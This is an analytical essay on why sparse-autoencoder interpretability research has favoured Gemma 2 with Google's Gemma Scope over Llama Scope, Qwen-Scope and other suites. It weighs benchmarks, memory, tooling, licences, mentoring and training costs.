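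Training length may matter less than it seems. Karvonen and colleagues found that many scores for 16K-wide SAEs had moved most of the way to their final level after 50 million of the 500 million training tokens. By Gao and colleagues' rule, a 131K-wide SAE would need about 3.5 times as many, or 175 million. EleutherAI's unfinished SAEs for Llama 3 8B had probably seen about 460 million, so they may be more usable than one would expect of unfinished SAEs. But this is a rough extrapolation from a smaller model, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that small gains in a score can correspond to large improvements in quality.

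There are large gaps in the evidence on Llama SAEs. SAEBench and AxBench leave out Llama, and the probing study used only one of Llama Scope's 256 SAEs. None of the three tested EleutherAI's or Goodfire's SAEs. Someone choosing a Llama SAE for steering can look at Goodfire's demonstrations but has no AxBench score to compare with Gemma Scope's.

Filling some of these gaps wouldn't take much compute. Running all eight SAEBench tests on a 16K-wide SAE for Gemma 2 2B takes under two hours on an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card. At that speed, testing Llama Scope's 64 residual-stream SAEs would take about five days. Llama 3.1 8B is about three times as large as Gemma 2 2B and Llama Scope's SAEs are wider, so the tests would actually take several times longer, but a university group could still run them.

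A lower score for Llama Scope might reflect Llama rather than the SAEs. To separate the two, someone would have to train SAEs with both suites' recipes on the same model and text, with matching widths and L0s. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to claim that Google trains better SAEs than OpenMOSS, but it doesn't matter much to most users, since they have to take the language model and its SAEs together.

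## Why researchers chose Gemma 2, and how strongly

Tests so far have found no sign that Google's SAEs are much better than OpenMOSS's. If Gemma Scope drew researchers to Gemma 2, it was probably for other reasons, such as the size of the model or the tools around it. The size of this effect is also uncertain, and some evidence is against there being one.

### How much SAE research uses Gemma 2

Nobody seems to have published a count of which language models SAE studies use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies, but sorts them by how they build an SAE, what they do with it and which language task they address. The survey also records the model each study used, and its research register is online, so someone could probably make the count from it.

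There doesn't seem to be a dated comparison of citations to the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope papers either. Citation counts would be weak evidence anyway, because people cite suites they don't use. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen team presents SAEs for its own models, cites both papers in a single sentence.

Download counts are no better a measure. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) published SAEs for two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models as *REINS-SAE*. Hugging Face doesn't track downloads for that repository and shows no figure, so a ranking by downloads would miss such sets.

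Even a reliable count wouldn't show that Gemma Scope caused the interest in Gemma 2. Google released Gemma 2 2B on the same day as Gemma Scope, so there is no earlier period to compare with. A better test would compare how often Gemma 2 is used in SAE papers and in other interpretability papers. If it were much more common in the SAE papers, its SAEs would probably be the reason, but if it were equally common in both, researchers may simply have liked the model.

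Without such a test, individual papers are the best evidence. Several from 2026 use ready-made SAEs for Gemma and Llama side by side:

- *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures reconstruction for SAEs from Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope, as well as OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2.
- *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) uses Gemma 2 2B, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B with both widths of Llama Scope.
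- *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) covers four layers of Llama 3.1 8B and four layers in each of three sizes of Gemma 3, along with GPT-2, Pythia and Mistral.
- *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) covers six models, including Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and the DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama.

These examples show that Llama Scope is still in use about two years after its release, but they can't establish Gemma's share of the field.

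Some studies use Llama as the secondary model. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests Gemma 3 27B first, then uses Llama 3.1 8B to check whether the findings hold for another model family. The researchers say they chose standard public models, SAEs and labels to audit "the interpretability stack practitioners actually use". This is one of the few stated reasons for such a choice, and it suggests that people in the field see Google's suites as the default, though that is an impression rather than a measurement.

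*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) mainly studies Gemma 3 rather than Gemma 2. McDougall and colleagues announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025, and by May 2026 Chopra had used it to study Gemma 3 1B. If researchers follow Google's autoencoder suites from one generation of Gemma to the next, the suites probably matter more to their choice than anything special about Gemma 2. But some may just have wanted a newer model.

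### Demand for Llama

Llama had many users before any of these suites existed. He et al. described Llama 3.1 8B as widely used and hoped that Llama Scope would give researchers a common language for sharing results. Goodfire wanted to cover leading open models, "especially large-scale models like Llama 3.3 70B".

That demand persisted more than a year after Gemma Scope. In November 2025, Neuronpedia announced in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* that it had added the 70B model "by popular demand", in time for authors answering reviewers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Users could send up to four prompts at once and see which of Goodfire's latents fired.

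Llama 3.3 70B takes up about 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, so most people can't run it on their own machines and have to rely on hosted access. The largest Gemma 2 model has 27 billion parameters, so anyone who wanted results on a much larger model had reason to choose Llama, even though it had an SAE at only one of its 80 layers.

The same update added another set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, covering seven layers. Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen had used them, along with SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B, to reproduce research on a "misaligned persona", a set of latents linked to bad behaviour. Users could run live inference and steering with the Llama SAEs at launch, so researchers who wanted a chat model had some choice outside Google's suites.

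### Coverage and choice of sparsity

If coverage explains the preference for Gemma, it should matter most in studies that need many layers or several versions of each SAE. In one such study, Chopra finetuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared its activations on the same text before and after. The raw activations barely changed direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. But when he ran them through 262K-wide SAEs, the similarity between the latent values fell as low as 0.56.

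A single unusual SAE could produce a result like that, so Chopra repeated the comparison with three widths at each of three layers and found the same pattern. Llama Scope has only two widths. The study of automatic labels used every layer of Gemma 3 27B, then varied both width and L0. It could not have varied L0 with Llama Scope, which has only one sparsity level.

Many studies don't need this much choice. The comparison of intervention strengths needed two SAE widths for Llama 3.1 8B, which Llama Scope provided. Both suites cover every layer of a capable model, so layer coverage can't explain why someone who needs one SAE per layer would choose Gemma 2 over Llama 3.1.

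### The three-month lead

EleutherAI published SAEs for Llama 3 8B about three weeks before Gemma Scope came out, but those SAEs didn't become the standard. Most of them were unfinished, and Meta soon replaced Llama 3 8B.

Google released the first complete suite of sparse autoencoders for a modern open model, about three months before Llama Scope came out. A project that started in September 2024 and needed autoencoders for every layer had little alternative to Gemma 2. By 2026 there were plenty of alternatives, so that short lead can only matter now if something built early on, such as a benchmark or a tool, still leads researchers to choose Gemma.

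### Memory

A language model and an SAE stored at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight take up roughly

$$2 \times \big(\text{model weights} + 2 \times \text{width} \times \text{activation size}\big) \text{ bytes}$$

Gemma 2 2B has about 2.6 billion weights, and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) gives its activation size as 2,304. A 16K-wide SAE therefore has about 75 million weights and adds only 0.15 GB.

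| Language model and SAE width | Model | SAE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16K | 5.2 GB | 0.15 GB | about 5.4 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32K | 16.1 GB | 0.5 GB | about 16.6 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128K | 16.1 GB | 2.1 GB | about 18.2 GB |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131K | 18.5 GB | 1.9 GB | about 20.4 GB |

These totals leave out the working memory needed to process text, which grows with the length and number of prompts. Gemma 2 2B fits easily on Google Colab's free 15 GB graphics card. Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit there at 16 bits, even without an SAE. Storing its weights as 8-bit numbers would roughly halve the memory, but it would also slightly change the activations that researchers are trying to study.

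Most of the difference in memory comes from the language models, since even the wider Llama SAE takes up only about an eighth of the memory that it and its model need together. A student with a small graphics card therefore has a good reason to choose Gemma 2 2B, but the same reason applies to any small model. It doesn't apply to Gemma 2 9B, which needs slightly more memory than Llama 3.1 8B. Wu and colleagues used the 9B model in AxBench, and Kantamneni and colleagues used it for most of their probing tests, so they can't have chosen Gemma to save memory.

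### Labels and live inference

Neuronpedia offers much the same basic tools for both families. For the Llama Scope SAEs that He and colleagues trained, a visitor can browse the passages that activate a latent, search the descriptions, or type in text and see which latents fire. If these tools were the main reason researchers chose Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B should have caught up once the site supported it.

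Gemma still had more supporting labels and tools. In the November update, Neuronpedia replaced many of the labels for Gemma 2 2B and 9B using an improved method, and added pages for the three 27B layers that Google covers. The update listed no new labels for Llama Scope. Users could also rebuild a Gemma 2 2B attribution graph with either Google's transcoders or a cross-layer set and compare the two.

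Chopra's study shows how ready-made labels can save time. After finding which latents finetuning most often switched on or off, he downloaded their labels from Neuronpedia instead of producing his own. GPT-5.4-mini then sorted them into seven groups, such as code, safety and reasoning. Any errors in the Neuronpedia labels carry over into these results.

He could have produced them fairly cheaply, though. His nine SAEs have about a million latents in total, which would cost about $200 to describe at Paulo and colleagues' price. Existing labels are therefore convenient, but the lack of them isn't much of a barrier to using another model, at least for someone who can write the code.

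### Loading the SAEs

Most researchers load public SAEs with SAELens, an open-source library that can also edit activations while the model runs. The Hugging Face instructions for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* are only a few lines of code, in which the user fills in the names of the release and the SAE. Without such a library, each user would have to work out how a suite stores its weights and whether to rescale the activations first.

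*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), a study of Gemma 2 2B, describes Gemma Scope as available through SAELens, covering every layer and sublayer, and already having latent descriptions written by a language model. The researchers don't say they chose Gemma for these reasons, but it's easy to see why they would appeal to a small project.

SAELens can load Llama Scope too, so its support for Gemma Scope doesn't explain a preference for Gemma in ordinary SAE work. It mainly gives both suites an advantage over SAEs in unusual formats. Circuit tracing is different, because circuit-tracer came with Google's transcoders but not Llama Scope's.

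### Benchmarks that use Gemma 2

Benchmarks give later researchers a reason to use the same model even if they don't care about Gemma Scope. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained seven SAE designs at three widths and six sparsity levels on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Someone with a new design can compare it with all 126 SAEs, but only by training it on the same layer of the same model.

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* presents a new activation rule for SAEs and tests it on Gemma 2 2B at layer 12 and Pythia-160M at layer 8, the same models and layers that SAEBench uses. It also copies SAEBench's numerical precision for Gemma and its way of supplying activations during training. Because the paper itself documents SAEBench's influence, the benchmark is one of the better-supported reasons researchers chose Gemma 2.

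On Gemma, the study starts from SAEs trained with SAEBench's setup, not Google's. Studies like this add to the count of Gemma 2 papers but don't show that researchers wanted Gemma Scope. Karvonen and colleagues also tested Gemma Scope's SAEs, so Gemma Scope may have influenced their choice of model, but this is an inference.

AxBench had a similar effect, because Jørgensen and Hansen had to go back to Gemma Scope to answer its criticism of SAEs properly. Each reply adds more results on Gemma, which makes Gemma more convenient for the next comparison. The study of single-token features also used additional SAEs from other researchers on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B to compare activation rules on the same language model.

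Another benchmark, *MIB* (2025), weakens the case. It tests interpretability methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small. *MIB* chose these models to cover a range of sizes, families and abilities, and also considered how prominent each was in interpretability research. It found both Gemma and Llama generally capable on the tasks and gave neither special status.

Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe CLaS-Bench, which tests how well different methods make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer in a chosen language. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while a version of this method based on SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods worked at different layers, so the gap may not come entirely from the SAE, but AxBench found a similar gap on Gemma.

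Researchers can also run SAEBench's tests on other models. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies many of them to SAEs for Qwen3-8B. Researchers who do this can't directly compare their results with the published Gemma SAEs and have the extra work of training new baselines.

### Tutorials and mentoring

Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope with a tutorial and an interactive demo, which made it easier for newcomers to start with Gemma. Google kept producing this kind of material. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, October 2025) explains how to train an SAE, map its latents and steer a model with them, but it came out too late to have caused any of the early interest.

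Personal influence may have mattered more. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, co-authored Gemma Scope, the 2025 tutorial, SAEBench, and Kantamneni and colleagues' probing study. A junior researcher working with someone at DeepMind would find it easier to get help with a Gemma SAE that behaved strangely than with a Llama one.

If mentoring explained most of the interest in Gemma 2, the model should be much less common in papers without DeepMind authors. AxBench uses Gemma 2, and Neuronpedia lists it as work by Stanford's NLP group, but one such paper doesn't rule out a large effect. Mentoring is a plausible cause, but the size of its effect is unknown because nobody seems to have compared papers with and without DeepMind authors.

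### Licences and access

Lieberum and colleagues released the original Gemma Scope SAEs under CC-BY-4.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use as long as users give credit. However, the SAEs are of little use without Gemma 2, which has a custom licence from Google. Llama also has a custom licence, and both Google and Meta ask users to accept their terms before downloading the models.

In a comment on *Mechanistic Interpretability of Llama 3.2*, an open replication of SAE research on a Llama model, the head of the DeepMind team wrote that Gemma 2 was "about as open as llama". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the similar terms of the two licences support his claim. Several of the 2026 papers also use both model families, so the licences can't be much of an obstacle for academic research. They could matter more to companies, whose choices are less likely to appear in published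 papers.

### What Alibaba released for Qwen

Google trained full suites for its own models, and in spring 2026 Alibaba did something similar. *Qwen-Scope* covers the residual stream at every layer of seven models:

| Language model | Layers | SAE widths and L0s |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B base | 28 | 32K, at 50 and 100 |
| Qwen3-8B base | 36 | 64K, at 50 and 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B base | 24 | 32K, at 50 and 100 |
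| Qwen3.5-9B base | 32 | 64K, at 50 and 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B instruction-tuned | 64 | 80K, at 50 and 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B base | 48 | 32K at 50; 128K at 100 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B base | 40 | 32K at 50; 128K at 100 |

The Qwen team counts these as 14 groups of SAEs, two for each model. Each group has one SAE per layer, for a total of 544 SAEs. The last two models are mixtures of experts, so each token passes through only some of the model's MLPs. For these models, the wider SAEs also have the higher L0, so users can't tell whether a difference between the two groups comes from width or sparsity.

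The SAEs use TopK and were trained on private text from Qwen's own pretraining data. The team discarded activations with extremely large values, which occurred most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B at the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* points out that the team doesn't specify the cutoff. Outsiders therefore can't exactly match the training conditions when they measure the SAEs' reconstruction error.

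Alibaba presents the suite mainly as a tool for building models. In one example, Qwen3 mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the active latents by strength, found one for Chinese, and suppressed it, after which the answer stayed in English. In another, raising a latent for classical Chinese changed the style of a modern story without changing the direction of the plot. Both are single cases, so they don't show how often this works.

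The team also uses latents to look for redundant questions in benchmarks. For example, one maths problem asks what percentage of some spools of thread are blue, and another asks what percentage of some socks are red, but both require the same reasoning. The team records which latents are active on the last token of each question and counts the distinct ones across the benchmark. If most questions activate the same latents, a much smaller set of questions might rank models almost as well. Counting latents also takes far less work than testing many models on every question.

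Two other uses change how a model trains. During finetuning, the team penalises the model for activating latents of an unwanted language, to discourage it from switching languages. In reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, endless repetition is rare, so a model gets few chances to learn to avoid it. The team therefore raises the activation of latents linked to repetition to produce repetitive answers deliberately, and trains the model to avoid them.

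Unlike Google's suites, Qwen-Scope has no SAEs for attention or MLP outputs. It also has no transcoders, so it isn't much help with attribution graphs. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses some of these gaps with SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. The SAEs were trained on public text.

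In June 2026, visitors to Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page could browse the latents but had to ask the site's staff to enable running their own text through the SAEs. A suite from the model's developer therefore may not come with the same tools as Gemma's.

### What Meta released for Llama

Meta has published a smaller set of networks for one Llama model. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, October 2025) released a transcoder for the MLP in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each transcoder has 131,072 latents, of which 128 are active on a given token. They were trained on 10 billion tokens of public web text.

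The researchers wanted to know whether they could detect a faulty step in a model's written reasoning from its internal activity. They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders and built an attribution graph for each step. They then trained a classifier to predict whether the step was correct from measurements of its graph, such as how many latents were active and how densely they were connected.

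| Task | AUC from graphs | Best baseline AUC | Share of steps that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.2% |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 1.2% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 6.6% |

The graphs beat every baseline, including simple probes on the model's activations, but they are far from a practical error detector. To catch 95% of the wrong steps in the school maths problems, the classifier would also flag about 80% of the correct ones. About one in thirteen flagged steps would be wrong, compared with one in fifteen if it flagged every step. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computing power for everyday use.

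Meta's transcoders fill a gap, because Llama Scope has nothing trained on the instruction-tuned model. But they are far from a full suite, since they cover only one model at one site, with one width and one sparsity level. The release has no SAEs for the residual stream or the attention outputs.

They are also harder to use than Google's transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. One layer's file in *crv-8b-instruct-transcoders* is 2.15 GB, so all 32 layers need about 69 GB, or about 85 GB with the language model. That is slightly too much for an 80 GB graphics card unless the software leaves some weights on disk. Facebook's model card, *TopK Transcoder Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*, tells users to install a modified copy of circuit-tracer because the original didn't yet support TopK transcoders. The transcoders' licence allows only non-commercial use.

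Zhao and colleagues could have avoided training transcoders by switching to Gemma 2 2B. They chose Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before they had transcoders for it, because they needed a model that reliably writes out its reasoning when asked. Most of them also worked at Meta, which probably made Llama the natural choice.

### Researchers who train their own SAEs

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) appeared in January 2026, before Qwen-Scope, and trained its own SAEs for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. This is some evidence against the idea that ready-made suites decide which models people study. If they did, few researchers would have used Qwen before Qwen-Scope, and most would have used Alibaba's SAEs afterwards.

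Some researchers kept training their own SAEs after Alibaba released Qwen-Scope. *SAEPO* (2026), which uses SAE latents to work out which parts of an answer deserve credit during reinforcement learning, trained SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 7B. Of these three models, Qwen-Scope covers only Qwen3-1.7B, and its SAEs keep at least 50 latents active per token. The researchers wanted only 8 for that model, so Qwen-Scope would not have met their needs.

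Both papers used sparsify, EleutherAI's training library, for their Qwen SAEs. EleutherAI's early Llama SAEs never became a standard, but sparsify made it easier for other people to work on whichever model they liked. The library may have done more for research outside Gemma than the Llama SAEs did.

Training SAEs has become realistic for fairly small teams. In *REINS-SAE*, Ding and five colleagues trained an SAE for every layer of Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B, 56 in all. They used 350 million tokens per layer, less than a tenth of what DeepMind used for even its narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs. A seventh of the text came from safety datasets, because they wanted to study refusals. On the 4B model, the SAEs had an average error of about 11%, and fewer than 1% of the latents were dead.

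Even less text may be enough for some purposes. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs for Qwen3-8B that learned from different amounts of data, apparently counted in tokens. For one 64K-wide design, the results with two very different budgets were:

| Measure (higher is better) | 5 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.852 | 0.866 |
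| Resistance to feature absorption | 0.974 | 0.880 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.703 | 0.669 |

The SAE trained on a hundredth of the data did almost as well on the first two measures and better on the other two. Loss recovered is a lenient measure, and according to the paper's subtitle, good results on such tests don't guarantee that another training run would find the same latents. A researcher who plans to interpret individual latents should therefore still want longer training. But someone who needs a rough SAE for a single layer now has much less reason to choose a language model because Gemma Scope covers it.

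This was harder in 2024, when there was less evidence about how little data is enough to train an SAE. Gemma Scope therefore probably attracted researchers most strongly in its first year or so, even though the papers from 2026 show most clearly how widely researchers now spread their work.

### Which causes mattered most

Of the reasons for choosing Gemma 2, benchmarks have the best direct evidence, because later papers describe copying SAEBench's choice of model and layer. This influence is mostly limited to researchers who design new kinds of SAE, since someone studying refusals, for example, has no particular need for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

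For people who want to trace a computation, it probably mattered more that Gemma 2 2B was small and had a complete set of transcoders. Neither would have been enough alone, since people could have used GPT-2 or Pythia, which are smaller still, or Llama 3.1 8B, which had transcoders for every layer by October 2024. Gemma 2 2B was also more capable than the older small models. Circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia then made it the easiest model to start with, and their developers may have chosen it for the same reasons.

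Researchers had less reason to choose Gemma 2 for steering or for studying chat models. Such work often needs SAEs for only one good layer, and Google's original suite covered just three layers of one chat model. Goodfire's SAEs were a reasonable alternative for anyone who could run Llama or use a hosted version, and the demand for the 70B model suggests that some researchers cared more about the language model than about having a complete suite of SAEs.

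Licences probably made little difference, and the three-month lead mattered mainly because people built tools and benchmarks early on. Mentoring may be one of the larger causes, since it would also help explain why SAEBench used Gemma. One way to check is to compare the models used in papers with and without DeepMind authors in the register of 138 studies.
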